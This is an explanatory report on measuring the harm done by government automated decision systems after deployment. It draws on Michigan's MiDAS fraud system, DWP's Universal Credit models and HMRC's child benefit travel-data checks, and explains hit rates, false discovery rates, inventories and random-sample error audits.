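# Measuring the harm done by government AI systems after deployment

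## How automated government decisions work and where they go wrong

Governments use automated systems to help decide who gets a benefit, whose claim staff check, whose payment stops and whom investigators pursue. Measuring the harm these systems do after deployment means finding out how often they lead to wrong decisions in real cases and what happens to people as a result. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a review for the US standards agency NIST, reported that methods and even common terms for monitoring systems in use were still at an early stage. It treated this monitoring as separate from measuring how widely people adopt a system. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of one public employment agency, reported that there are comparatively few independent evaluations of deployed systems in welfare and employment.

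A public-sector AI system, in the broad sense, is any automated system, machine-learned or rule-based, that a public body uses to make or steer decisions about people. This includes a program that learned from past fraud cases, and also one that only compares two databases, as when HMRC, the UK tax authority, checked child benefit claims against travel records. The broad definition matters because several of the best-documented failures involved no machine learning. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency ran a fraud system called MiDAS on "logic trees", or fixed chains of if-then rules. Judge David Lawson of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" in a ruling in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises*, a suit by people the agency had accused of fraud. *Beyond Explanation* (2026), a paper on access to evidence in disputes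 over algorithms, lists thirty cases about government benefits, including Robodebt, the Australian scheme that raised welfare debts from averaged income, and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, over which a government resigned.

A narrow definition also lets an agency answer a question truthfully while revealing very little. In October 2026 the MP Ben Spencer asked the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) how many claims AI had referred for investigation and what share of those referrals proved right. DWP replied, in the UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and gave no rates. Yet the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) explains that since May 2022 a machine learning model has scored requests for advances (early payments of Universal Credit, the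 main working-age benefit) and sent the riskiest to caseworkers. DWP picks other claims for review with simple business rules and is testing an AI model for that job too, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). Claimants get the same request for evidence whether rules or AI selected their claim.

### From data to repayment

When a part-time worker claims a benefit that tops up her wages, the office holds her claim form and a monthly file of wages from employers. These inputs are the first record in her case, provided the office keeps them as they were at the time. Records from Michigan show why it should. They pointed to a fault in importing data, so Michigan's MiDAS system often accused people without all the information it needed, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*.

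Her employer pays every four weeks, so once a year two paydays fall in the same month. The system compares the file with her declaration, finds a month with twice her usual wages, and raises a flag, which marks a case for checking, suspension or refusal. A rule-based system can log which rule triggered the flag and when, while a learned model can log the score and the threshold it crossed. When DWP's advances model flags a case, payment pauses until a caseworker responds.

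A caseworker is then supposed to review the case. In DWP's Targeted Case Reviews, an agent reads the claim, asks for evidence through the claimant's online journal, allows two weeks, and then interviews the claimant by telephone. The review leaves a record of the agent's user name, the edits to the file and the evidence. For advances, DWP mixes the model's referrals with control cases and removes the risk score so that staff do not know a model picked the claim. On Michigan's file screens, the word "batch" beside a stage of a case meant that MiDAS had moved the case on by itself, and only a staff edit proved that a person had been involved. For one claimant, Kristen Mendyk, "batch" appeared beside several stage changes that happened within seconds of each other, between eight in the evening and one in the morning. Even a staff member's name would have been limited evidence of independent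 judgement, because staff who made fraud findings applied the same logic trees as MiDAS.

A person or a computer system then makes the decision. By default, Michigan's MiDAS system classified claimants as having committed intentional fraud if they did not answer a questionnaire within 10 days online or 14 days on paper. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same classification, even if the claimant wrote that the mistake was innocent. MiDAS had no way to determine intent. The decision is recorded as a code with a date, which can look orderly even when the reasoning behind it is missing.

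The only records of the letter are a copy and a posting date, neither of which proves that anyone read it. MiDAS sent two notices with the same title and form number but different contents. Mendyk had moved, and several of the agency's letters to her came back as undeliverable. She accepted that it was her duty to keep her address current.

When an office suspends someone's payments, the payment ledger shows a gap, and the length of that gap is one of the most useful numbers the office holds. *Risky business*, Stevens's article on fraud checks in the UK, relays MP Kate Osamor's account of hearing from 29 constituents whose Universal Credit had been suspended, in the worst case for 11 months. UK claimants who miss the two-week deadline for evidence may lose payments before anyone has decided their case, so an office that counts only decisions will overlook them.

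Appeal records cover only the people who appeal. In Michigan, people had 30 days to do so, and the agency did not mention in its notices that it could accept a late appeal for good cause. In the UK, according to DWP's official transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, claimants appeal "as standard, with no distinct process for the model". That is fair enough for claimants, but a count of successful appeals will not by itself show which cases the model flagged.

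Repayment leaves the longest record, including a debt, deductions and sometimes a refund. Michigan demanded the overpayment, a penalty of two to four times that amount, and interest, then took claimants' tax refunds and finally their wages. One claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, faced a penalty of $28,380 on an alleged overpayment of $7,095. Refunds can reveal an error years later. DWP rescinded almost 200 fraud penalties issued between 2023 and 2025, citing procedural errors and "insufficient evidence", according to Civil Service World's *DWP gives back thousands of pounds in wrongly-collected fraud penalties* (2026).

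### Error and harm

An error is a decision or flag that is wrong in law or fact. Harm is a loss to a person, in money, time, health or family life. Because the two often occur together, people may be tempted to count one and report it as the other.

Suppose the caseworker notices the two paydays and clears the part-time worker's flag the same afternoon, before the payment run. The flag was wrong, but it did the worker no harm, and she never hears of it. DWP's advances model comes fairly close to this for the requests that staff go on to approve. *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a DWP fairness assessment with the same title as the transparency record, gives a median delay of one day for these requests. The median doesn't show how long the slowest cases take, though, and the National Audit Office pointed out that a referral also requires people to find and supply extra evidence.

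Errors of law can be harmless too. In 2022 Australia gave officials discretion over whether to cut off a jobseeker who had missed required activities, but nobody updated the computer system to match, as iTnews reported in *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*. The system automatically cancelled payments for 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024, according to Wong and Mitchell's *Shadows of robodebt as welfare unlawfully cancelled*. The country's ombudsman found the cancellations unlawful. The employment department (DEWR) announced in *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* that it would compensate only people who had suffered detriment, and one of the questions it considers is whether the person still needed income support at the time. Someone who already had other means may have lost nothing from the unlawful decision.

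A correct decision can also cause harm. For example, a man might fail to report that his partner has started work. The office correctly works out that it has overpaid him £3,000 and lawfully deducts the money from his later payments. He falls behind with the rent and loses his flat. Anyone who re-decided his case would find no error. Checking a claim can be harmful in itself. In Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026), a woman says that repeated reviews of her claim harmed her and that DWP carried them out despite knowing her history of suicidal thoughts. If she is right, the reviews hurt her whatever each of them concluded.

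A single measure of loss can miss most of the people affected, even when the errors are undisputed. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that when Michigan re-examined its fraud findings, it owed a refund in only 13% of the cases it reversed. In many of the others, the state had never collected the penalty, but the people had still been on file as fraudsters for months or years.

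### One office, four error rates

A hypothetical benefit office handles 100,000 claims, and 2,000 of the claimants are not entitled to their payments. (That 2% is close to DWP's figure for benefit fraud, 2.2%, which is a share of spending rather than of claims.) The office's system flags 5,000 claims, and the office stops all of them. Of those 5,000 claimants, 1,000 are not entitled.

| | Flagged and stopped | Not flagged | Total |
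|---|---|---|---|
| Not entitled | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Entitled | 4,000 | 94,000 | 98,000 |
| Total | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |

Four rates come out of this table:

- **Hit rate**: the share of flagged people who are not entitled. 1,000 ÷ 5,000 = 20%.
- **False discovery rate**: the share of flagged people who are entitled, which is one minus the hit rate. 4,000 ÷ 5,000 = 80%.
- **False positive rate**: the share of all entitled people whom the system wrongly flagged. 4,000 ÷ 98,000 = 4.1%.
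- **Miss rate**: the share of people not entitled whom the system failed to flag. 1,000 ÷ 2,000 = 50%.

The same 4,000 wrongly flagged people make up 80% of everyone flagged and 4.1% of everyone who should not have been flagged. An agency that wants to sound careful will quote the 4.1% and a newspaper will quote the 80%, and both figures are correct. Accuracy, the share of all claims that the system sorted correctly, is misleading here because the system scores 95%, while one that never flagged anybody would score 98%.

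Michigan's MiDAS system flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. When the state reviewed some of them, it found that 93% were wrong, as Michigan Public reported in *State review* (2016). That figure is the false discovery rate for the reviewed cases, not the share of claimants the agency accused. Calculating a false positive rate would also require the number of honest claimants. If 93% of all the flags were wrong, there would have been almost 50,000 wrong accusations, whereas the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000.

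In the invented office, where 2% of claimants are not entitled, staff checking 5,000 claims at random would have found about 100 such people. The system found 1,000 among the 5,000 it stopped. The office can truthfully say that its system is ten times better than random checks, even though four in five of the people it stopped were entitled to their money. The multiple is the hit rate (20%) divided by the base rate (the share of all claimants who are not entitled), so when the base rate is low, a system can have a high multiple and still stop mostly people who are entitled.

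In its July 2025 assessment, DWP found the advances model 2.9 times more effective than a random sample at identifying fraudulent requests, but gave no hit rate. Calculating the hit rate requires the base rate, the share of all requests that are fraudulent. Schofield (2025), the department's most senior official, told a parliamentary committee in writing that DWP had no random enquiry programme to measure the base rate exactly. He reported that staff had rejected about 7,000 high-risk requests over three years, but not how many requests the model had flagged in that time.

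DWP puts fraud and error in advances at between zero and £60 million a year, out of £0.8 billion paid, so at most 7.5% by value. If the share by number were similar, a model 2.9 times better than random would have a hit rate of at most about 22%. This estimate is crude because value is a poor stand-in for number and it leaves out requests that staff turned down, so the true rate could differ a good deal. Still, the model looks more like the invented office than like a system that is usually right.

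Comparing targeted reviews with a random sample can mislead when the two count errors differently. In 2024–25 DWP completed 923,630 Targeted Case Reviews and found 187,800 claims (20%) incorrect, including some where it was paying people too little, according to its *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025). Some 736,000 people went through a review of a correct claim. The National Audit Office compared the 20% with the 24% that DWP found by testing claims at random for its annual statistics, which on its face makes targeting worse than chance. DWP says the rates differ because the random test records any discrepancy from 10p upwards, while the reviews look for larger ones. That seems reasonable, but it means that nobody can tell from these two numbers whether the targeting works.

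### Indicators, and what makes one valid

Agencies seldom lead with any of these rates. The indicators they publish fall into three types. Input indicators count what an agency uses, such as systems, staff or money. Output indicators count what the agency produces with them, such as flags or completed reviews. Outcome indicators measure what happened to the people affected by the decisions.

The US federal inventory of AI use cases, which grew from 1,757 entries to 3,611 in a year, is an input indicator. The Beeck Center's *Governments Are Counting AI Tools. They Should Be Measuring Public Value* argues that a system which catches more fraud but wrongly cuts off eligible people "has failed". For DWP's Targeted Case Review, the National Audit Office listed five measures for 2024–25: 6,061 agents, 1.07 cases per agent per day, 924,000 cases completed, a 20% hit rate and £478 million saved.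 The agents are an input, the cases and daily pace are outputs, and the savings are an outcome for the Treasury. The hit rate comes closest to measuring the effect on claimants, because it shows how often DWP reviewed them and found nothing, but it doesn't measure how the reviews affected them.

*Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) makes a related distinction between control-oriented measures (money saved, violations detected) and support-oriented ones (people reached, harm prevented). It also grades systems by whether the state or the recipient bears the burden of a false positive. When the burden falls on the recipient, a control-oriented measure can count the recipient's loss as a success.

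An indicator of harm is valid if it rises when harm rises and does not fall for other reasons. Money saved is a very poor indicator by this test. If every claimant in the invented office receives £500 a month, stopping payments to 5,000 of them saves £2.5 million a month, but £2 million of that belongs to people who were entitled to it. Wrongly stopping payments to another 1,000 would increase the monthly savings by £500,000.

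The hit rate can mislead in less obvious ways. Suppose that next year 4,000 claimants are not entitled, and the system flags 7,000 people, 2,000 of them rightly. The hit rate has improved from 20% to 29%, but the number of entitled people who lost their payments has risen from 4,000 to 5,000. If fraud declines and the system stays the same, the hit rate drops even though no more honest claimants suffer than before. The number of appeals can also mislead, though it seems a more direct signal, because it also falls when letters go to old addresses.

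The number of entitled people whose claims were wrongly stopped is a better measure, because it rises with more wrong stops and a change in the amount of fraud does not by itself lower it. It needs some measure of severity beside it, because the count is the same whether 4,000 people got their money back the next day or waited 11 months. The hypothetical office does not know that 4,000 of its 5,000 stopped claims belonged to entitled people, because its records count every stopped claim as a success unless somebody reviews the individual cases.

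## What governments count now

The invented office could still publish many figures, such as the number of systems it runs (one), its 5,000 flags and its savings of £2.5 million a month. Most of what governments publish about their automated systems today consists of figures like these.

### Inventories and registers

The best-known list is the American one, for which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, has federal agencies report their AI "use cases" every year. The 2025 list, published in April 2026, has 3,611 entries. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) puts the growth over a year at 105%, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts it at 69%. The figures differ because they start from different totals. The 105% is growth from 1,757 entries, and the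 69% fits the 2024 total of 2,133 in PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies*. Only about half of the 3,611 entries, 1,818, are systems that agencies have deployed or piloted.

Each entry counts once, whether it is a back-office tool or a system that helps process benefit claims. The inventories also leave out some uses. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies omit common commercial products and certify once a year that they use them, unless the use is high-impact. Brookings notes that agencies write their own entries, that some offices are unsure what to report, and that the list excludes AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency. According to FedScoop, the Justice Department's 2023 inventory listed the FBI's use of Amazon's Rekognition, but its 2024 inventory did not. The two lists do not show whether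 the FBI had stopped using it.

The entries that matter most here are those that affect people's rights or benefits. In 2024 OMB had agencies mark systems that "control or significantly influence" such outcomes, and they marked 351. In 2025 it narrowed the test to systems that form "the principal basis" for an outcome. The number still rose to 445, but its share of the list fell from 16.5% to 12.3%. Brookings matched more than 1,000 entries across the two years and found 32 that had lost their high-risk label, including nine law enforcement tools at the Justice Department. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. A tool like DWP's advances model, which picks cases for a caseworker to decide, might well fall outside the narrower test too.

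For high-impact systems, agencies must provide information about testing before launch, impact assessments, monitoring and appeal processes. This is the closest the inventory comes to measuring harm, but it shows whether safeguards exist. The invented office could truthfully report that it tested the system, monitors the hit rate and allows claimants to appeal, without mentioning the 4,000 entitled people whose money it stopped. Brookings found that more than 85% of the deployed high-impact entries lacked some of the required information.

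The UK and the Netherlands publish descriptions of individual systems. Under the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, departments fill in a template for each tool. The template has a heading for appeals, but DWP gave no number of appeals in its record for the advances model. In the Dutch algorithm register, public bodies likewise describe their own systems, covering matters such as purpose, legal basis and human involvement. Both help readers understand how a system is supposed to work, but neither has a standard field for the number of wrong decisions, overturned decisions or people harmed. The number of records in them mostly reflects how diligently public bodies fill in the form.

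An agency that buys its system may have no error rate to report. The GovAI Coalition, a group of mostly US state and local governments, has vendors complete a form of 23 questions, including how well the product performs. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) read 39 completed forms and found no performance results in 21 of them, 18 of which mentioned a metric without giving a number. Of the vendors that gave figures, one claimed 90% accuracy "based on internal testing", and another reported cutting report-writing time by 70 to 90%. Vendors did much better at explaining what their products were for. The coalition publishes many of the forms in a searchable registry, and several vendors told the researchers that they saw the form as a way to reach customers, which makes them unlikely to volunteer their false positives.

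### Adoption indices and savings

Adoption indices survey staff instead of listing systems. The Center for Data Innovation's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index* (2026), which Google sponsored, draws on a survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries. It scores governments on their staff's enthusiasm for AI, confidence in using it, tools and guidance, use of AI in everyday work, and access to training. The center presents the index as a measure of the conditions for responsible use. This is partly justified, because untrained staff make mistakes. But all five scores describe public servants, so a benefit office whose staff like their system and use it every day would score well no matter how many claims it had wrongly stopped.

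Savings figures do concern results, though many are forecasts. *Measuring up*, by Parker (2026) of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, notes that UK government estimates of the possible gains from digital technology and AI run as high as £45 billion a year. According to the technology site Fudzilla, the UK's technology department told a committee that the £45 billion figure was based on automating all routine tasks and a tenth of the rest. Nick Davies of the Institute for Government, a think tank, responded that he did not know what a routine task was and was not sure the government did either.

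The Ada Lovelace Institute found that most studies of actual use measure time or cost but not whether the service improved (Markson 2026, *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'*). In some studies, staff are asked to estimate the time they saved but cannot answer that the tool slowed them down, according to Parker. Parker wants researchers to track error rates alongside time and cost.

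Governments can also respond with savings figures when asked directly for outcomes. When Ben Spencer questioned DWP in October 2026, he also asked for referral and outcome rates by protected characteristic, meaning traits such as sex, race and disability on which British law forbids discrimination. The reply from the minister Lilian Greenwood, published by UK Parliament, contained no rate for any group. Greenwood instead listed £14.6 billion of gross savings that the government has committed to by the end of 2030–31, up to 3,000 extra counter-fraud staff, more reviews of claims, new legal powers, and a fall in benefit fraud from 3.0% to 2.2% since 2021–22. The fall in fraud is a good outcome, but the rate would have fallen just as far if DWP had also stopped payments to many honest claimants.

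### From more use to better service

Behind many announcements about AI in government there is an argument that goes roughly like this:

1. A rising count shows that public bodies are using more AI.
2. The systems save money or staff time.
3. The money would otherwise have gone to people who were not entitled to it, and staff spend the time they gain on the people they serve.
4. The systems' mistakes cost people less than all this is worth.

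Therefore the service is getting better.

Counting AI systems is probably the most defensible part of this work. It is cheap, a common form lets outsiders compare agencies and years, and nobody can audit a system they don't know exists. Kuehnert and colleagues cite an earlier study, based on open records requests to 42 US agencies, which found that governments consistently lacked basic information about the AI systems they were using. Brookings could spot the 32 downgraded systems only because there was an inventory to search. However, a count can rise even when use does not. Brookings thinks some of the growth is likely due to clearer OMB instructions about what to report.

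The value of saved staff time depends on what managers do with it. Social workers in the Ada Lovelace Institute's research thought that AI transcription could cut their paperwork and leave more time for the relationships their work depends on. Some of their managers suggested that they might raise caseloads instead. Both uses would count as productivity gains, at least at first, but families would experience them differently.

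Suppose the invented office spends £250,000 a month running its system. Savings of £2.5 million would give a return of 10:1, but the return is only 2:1 if we count just the £500,000 that it rightly stopped. That is below the 3:1 that the Cabinet Office and HM Treasury usually expect of work against fraud and error, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). Neither ratio includes entitled people's losses among the costs.

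Inventories, indices and savings figures all leave out mistakes. HMRC's child benefit checks are a useful example because the National Audit Office has examined them in detail.

### HMRC's child benefit checks

Child Benefit goes to 6.9 million families. Once HMRC has accepted a claim for a newborn, it may have no further contact with the parent until the child turns 16, so a family that moves abroad without reporting it can keep receiving the money for years. HMRC used Home Office travel records to look for such families. These are mainly passenger details that airlines supply before departure, so they include people who booked a flight and never took it. The Home Office advised HMRC to treat the records as a starting point for enquiries and not as proof of where anyone lived.

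In a pilot between March and December 2024, HMRC sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 child benefit claimants, and the Home Office returned 4,262 who appeared to have been out of the country for 12 weeks or longer. HMRC removed 79 of these for reasons such as the claimant having died. Experienced staff then searched PAYE, the payroll system through which employers deduct income tax, for signs that the claimant was still working in the UK, and removed another 527. HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 straight away and wrote to ask for proof of residence. It ruled 2,245 of them (61%) ineligible, compared with about 50% for its other child benefit checks.

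On this evidence, HMRC forecast gross savings of £366 million over five years. Some smaller checks brought the forecast to £389 million for £28 million of spending, a return of about 14:1. The £28 million covers only HMRC's own costs, not those of the 1,411 families in the pilot whose payments it stopped while they were entitled to them. HMRC expected the checks to catch some entitled families, but estimated that they would be less than 1% of recipients and face a "small additional administrational burden". The 1,411 families were 0.7% of the sample, in line with that estimate, but they were 39% of the families whose payments HMRC stopped.

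The cross-government board that oversees such data sharing recommended a wider rollout, which began in August 2025. By then HMRC had changed the process on which the 14:1 return was based. The experienced staff it had planned to use were not yet available, so it brought in temporary staff. It judged the payroll check too complicated for them and moved the check to the end of the enquiry. People who had travelled to the European Economic Area now got a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. The travel data also covered absences over the past five years instead of the past 12 months, which HMRC had not planned and noticed only after the rollout had started. Staff decided on the letter and the change to the payroll check at a workshop in May 2025. HMRC told the National Audit Office that they had "felt empowered" to do so, but it did not alert the board.

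By the end of October HMRC had opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended payment in every one. As of April 2026 it had confirmed 9,010 of these claimants, or 38%, as ineligible. The comparable figure for the pilot is 54%, after the National Audit Office added back the cases that the payroll check had removed, to match the way HMRC ran the rollout. The rollout did worst in Northern Ireland, where people often fly out from a UK airport and return through Dublin and across the land border. There, 744 of the 826 families in the exercise were entitled to their money, according to the final figures in a letter from HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks, to Parliament's Treasury Committee (Marks, 2026).

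An inventory of AI would not necessarily have included any of this. HMRC told the National Audit Office that it did not use automated decision-making to open enquiries or suspend payments, because a member of staff made each decision.

### What HMRC was watching

During the pilot, HMRC monitored the number of claimants the Home Office sent it, the number of suspected frauds, the losses prevented and the share of opened cases that it confirmed as fraudulent. During the rollout, it tracked the number of compliant and non-compliant claims and the losses prevented. It had no direct measure or target for claimants' experiences.

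The number of compliant claims is a count of entitled people whose payments HMRC stopped, which is close to the measure the invented office lacks. But the count arrived late. Based on the National Audit Office's weekly figures, by the end of the week beginning 13 October, when HMRC realised something was wrong, it had opened about 18,200 enquiries and closed only about 1,300.

Telephone calls gave an earlier signal. In the week beginning 15 September, HMRC handled calls equal to 4% of its open enquiries. Two weeks later the figure was 13%, and by early November it was 19%. By February 2026, HMRC had handled over 22,500 calls about the rollout. Recorded complaints did not rise over the same period, but the figure covered all child benefit claims, so any extra complaints from this exercise would have been hard to see.

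HMRC cited the low level of complaints and compensation as evidence about claimants' experience. As of April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, an average of about £63. By Marks's figures, about 14,400 families were entitled to the benefit, so roughly one in 280 received anything beyond their backdated payments. This low rate is weak evidence that there was little harm, because claimants had to show financial loss or distress to qualify, and HMRC itself said that compensation mainly follows from a complaint.

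How long each family went without its money would be a better guide to severity, but HMRC could not give the National Audit Office an average. It had cleared 76% of the entitled families by mid-November and 93% by the end of December. About 1,000 entitled families therefore still had open enquiries at New Year, at least two months after their payments stopped.

### Why the counts of wrongly stopped families differ

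Published counts of the families who wrongly lost Child Benefit payments differ. A National Audit Office press notice gives "over 8000". Dunton (2026), in *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*, gives about 17,000, and The Detail's *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* gives 13,700.

The "over 8000" appears to be the 8,829 claimants whom HMRC confirmed as eligible through an enquiry. It leaves out 5,327 more whose payments HMRC restored automatically after it brought back a simpler payroll check in late October. Adding them gives 14,156, or 59% of all the families whose payments HMRC stopped, and the press notice gives the 59% in a note. The split between the two groups may be a little rough, because HMRC could not completely separate people cleared by payroll records from people cleared by their own evidence, according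 to a government answer on Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit* (2026).

The 17,000 figure was an incorrect interim count. Marks told MPs at a January hearing that HMRC had confirmed 17,048 claimants as eligible, 71% of the total, as recorded in the Treasury Committee's *Work of HM Revenue and Customs* (2026). He corrected this two months later because HMRC had mistakenly included cases that it had screened but never opened, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). The table compares the first published counts with the revised ones in Marks's September letter. The November count comes from a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit* (2025).

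| Position at | Eligible, as first published | Eligible, as revised | Ineligible, as revised | Ineligible share of closed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of October 2025 | 3,673 | 2,500 | 600 | 19% |
| End of November 2025 | 14,994 | 10,800 | 1,000 | 8% |
| End of December 2025 | 17,048 | 12,800 | 1,000 | 8% |
| February 2026 | 13,700 | 13,700 | 9,600 | 41% |
| 27 July 2026 | 14,400 | 14,400 | 9,300 | 39% |

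The most defensible figure is now 14,400, though about 100 enquiries were still open in July. Marks presented the March revision as good news because it made the exercise look more effective than the interim figures had, but even by the revised figures about 60% of the suspensions were wrong.

### Silence and telephone calls

The number of people HMRC had found ineligible, in the last column of the table, jumped strangely from about 1,000 at the end of December to 9,600 at the end of February. The number of eligible people rose by only 900 over the same two months.

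The explanation is almost certainly the people who never replied. HMRC's procedure was to end the payments of claimants who did not respond to its letter. At the January hearing Marks said that 5,600 enquiries were open and that these customers had not responded to letters or telephone calls, so HMRC deemed them to have left the country. HMRC closed most of its open cases over the following weeks. It therefore counted people who had not replied as ineligible, and they probably make up most of the 9,300, although neither Marks nor the National Audit Office separates them from people staff had shown to be living abroad.

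A family's failure to reply is fairly good evidence that it has moved abroad, since a family still in the UK has every reason to ring up when its money stops. But some letters get lost, and some people will have given up on a form with 70 questions. The pilot gives a hint of how often this happens. In November 2025 a minister's answer on Parallel Parliament gave the number of eligible claimants in the pilot as 933 out of 3,656, leaving nearly three-quarters ineligible. By June 2026 the National Audit Office put the eligible number at 1,411. The Detail reported that claimants had overturned around 14% of the pilot's findings of ineligibility on appeal, which would account for most of the change.

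People wrongly ruled ineligible also inflate the estimated savings. HMRC put gross savings from the rollout at £60 million on an estimated 9,500 ineligible claims, or about £6,300 each. On average, a family that never replied adds that amount whether it lives abroad or in the UK. Child Benefit for a first child is about £1,400 a year, so the estimate must cover several years of payments for a typical family.

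From late October HMRC let claimants confirm by phone that they lived in the UK, without sending documents. Its initial view was that this explained the lower share of ineligible people in the rollout. The National Audit Office thought it likely that the change had lowered the standard of evidence, and HMRC added that the simpler payroll check was less robust than the pilot's and favoured claimants. Some people who had moved abroad may have regained the benefit by phone. HMRC would have recorded them as wrongly stopped, which would have lowered the hit rate.

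So the 38% could be too high or too low. If one in ten of the 8,829 people whom HMRC confirmed as eligible had left the UK, the true hit rate would be about 42%. If one in ten of the 9,010 whom it ruled ineligible were still living in the UK, the rate would be about 34%. These one-in-ten error rates are invented, and finding the real ones would require re-deciding a random sample of the cases. Even at 42%, HMRC would have stopped payments to more than 13,000 entitled families.

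HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026 and put the payroll check back at the beginning. It now gives claimants at least a month to reply before it suspends payments, so most wrongly flagged families should have some paperwork to do but lose no money, if they get the letter. By 27 July it had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650. Marks told the committee that claimants in almost half of the closed cases were ineligible, compared with 39% in the first rollout. That comparison is not very informative, because five in six cases were still open and the first rollout's rate had risen from 8% at the end of December to 41% two months later.

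Marks also expected HMRC to lower its savings forecast, which had been about £350 million in the autumn 2024 budget. To limit the reduction, HMRC was working with the Home Office on proposals that included looking further back for people who had left. The five-year window in the first rollout had raised the risk of flagging parents over an absence that ended before their child was born. Marks promised safeguards against opening such enquiries.

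## Error audits

The invented office can estimate fairly cheaply how many of its 5,000 stops were wrong by running an error audit, in which independent staff decide a random sample of the cases again and count the mistakes.

### Auditing the stopped claims

An audit starts by defining its population, the full list of decisions that the result will describe. "Every claim stopped in the past year" is a better population than "every stopped claim still in dispute", which leaves out people who gave up. The office also has to decide in advance what question the audit will answer about each decision, for example whether the person was entitled to the money on the day the payments stopped.

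Next, the office numbers the 5,000 claims and has a computer pick 400 at random. It can't use the 400 files that are easiest to reach, or the 400 most forceful complaints, because these may differ from the rest in ways that nobody can correct for afterwards. Caseworkers who took no part in the original decisions then decide each case afresh from the evidence. They should not see what the system or the first caseworker concluded. The auditors can help conceal this by mixing in some claims that the office never stopped.

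Suppose the caseworkers find that 320 of the 400 stops were wrong, which is 80%. Another random 400 would have given a slightly different figure, so the office should publish an interval as well. The derivation is short:

1. Score each stopped claim 1 if the stop was wrong and 0 if it was right. If a share *p* of all the stops is wrong, the average score is *p* and the variance of the scores is *p*(1 − *p*). Here that is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.
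2. The average of *n* independent scores has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, or 0.16 ÷ 400 = 0.0004. Its square root, 0.02, is the standard error, the typical distance between a sample's result and the truth.
3. Averages of this many scores follow a bell curve closely, and 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of the middle. The margin is 1.96 × 0.02 = 0.039, or about 4 points.

The office can report that 76% to 84% of its stops were wrong, affecting roughly 3,800 to 4,200 people. If it repeated the audit many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

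The margin of error hardly depends on the size of the population. A sample of 400 from five million stopped claims would still have a margin of about 4 points, so a large agency can't claim it has too many cases to audit. Halving the margin, though, takes four times as many cases. If each re-decision takes two hours, 400 would take one person about five months.

### Auditing the claims that nobody stopped

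The system also missed 1,000 people who were not entitled. They are among the 95,000 claims it did not flag, about one in 95, so a random sample of 400 of those claims would contain only about four of them. The formula above gives a margin of 1 point around a rate of 1%, which is nearly useless, and it works badly when the count is this small. An exact calculation for four cases in 400 gives an interval from 0.27% to 2.5%, or about 260 to 2,400 missed people. The miss rate could then be anything from 21% to 71%, even if the office knew exactly how many people it had rightly stopped. To estimate the number of missed people to within a fifth, the office would need to find almost 100 of them, which means re-deciding about 9,000 claims.

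One random sample of all 100,000 claims would give a worse answer to the question that matters most to claimants, because only one claim in 20 was stopped. The office can instead use stratified sampling, dividing the claims into groups (strata) and sampling each separately. The table compares two ways of allocating 800 re-decisions.

| | Stopped claims | Unflagged claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claims in the office | 5,000 | 95,000 |
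| Sampled, with one random sample of 800 | 40 | 760 |
| Margin on the error rate | ±12 points | ±0.7 points |
| Sampled, with 400 from each group | 400 | 400 |
| Margin on the error rate | ±4 points | ±1 point |

The office must then weight the results by the size of each group, because the sample deliberately overrepresents stopped claims. It would find about 324 errors in its 800 cases, so without weighting the error rate would appear to be 40%. The weighted estimate is 80% of the 5,000 stopped claims plus about 1% of the other 95,000, which is about 5,000 wrong outcomes in 100,000 claims, or 5%.

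### Selective labels

Most agencies have no sample of unflagged claims. They know the outcome only for cases that somebody checked, which researchers call the selective labels problem. Suppose the office's staff correctly establish that 1,000 of the stopped claimants were not entitled. According to its records, the office has then caught everyone who was not entitled, because it checked no one else. HMRC's hit rates for child benefit have the same limit, since they cover only the families that the travel data picked out.

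The problem gets worse if the office trains its next system on these records. If the current system is good at spotting undeclared partners and bad at spotting cash-in-hand work, the records will contain hundreds of undeclared partners and hardly any cash jobs. The new system will therefore look for partners too, staff will find more of them, and undeclared partners will seem to cause nearly all of the fraud.

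The remedy is random referral, in which the office sends some randomly chosen unflagged claims each month through the same checks as the flagged ones, in the same queue and with no mark to tell them apart. DWP does much the same with the control cases for its advances model. This gives the office outcomes for claims that its system doesn't flag. The burden falls mostly on honest people, since about 396 of every 400 claimants referred at random each year would have to produce evidence for no benefit to themselves. That seems acceptable if the office keeps paying them while it checks, and much harder to justify if it doesn't.

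### What the auditors count as correct

The interval accounts only for chance in which cases were sampled, not for auditors' mistakes, which a larger sample won't remove.

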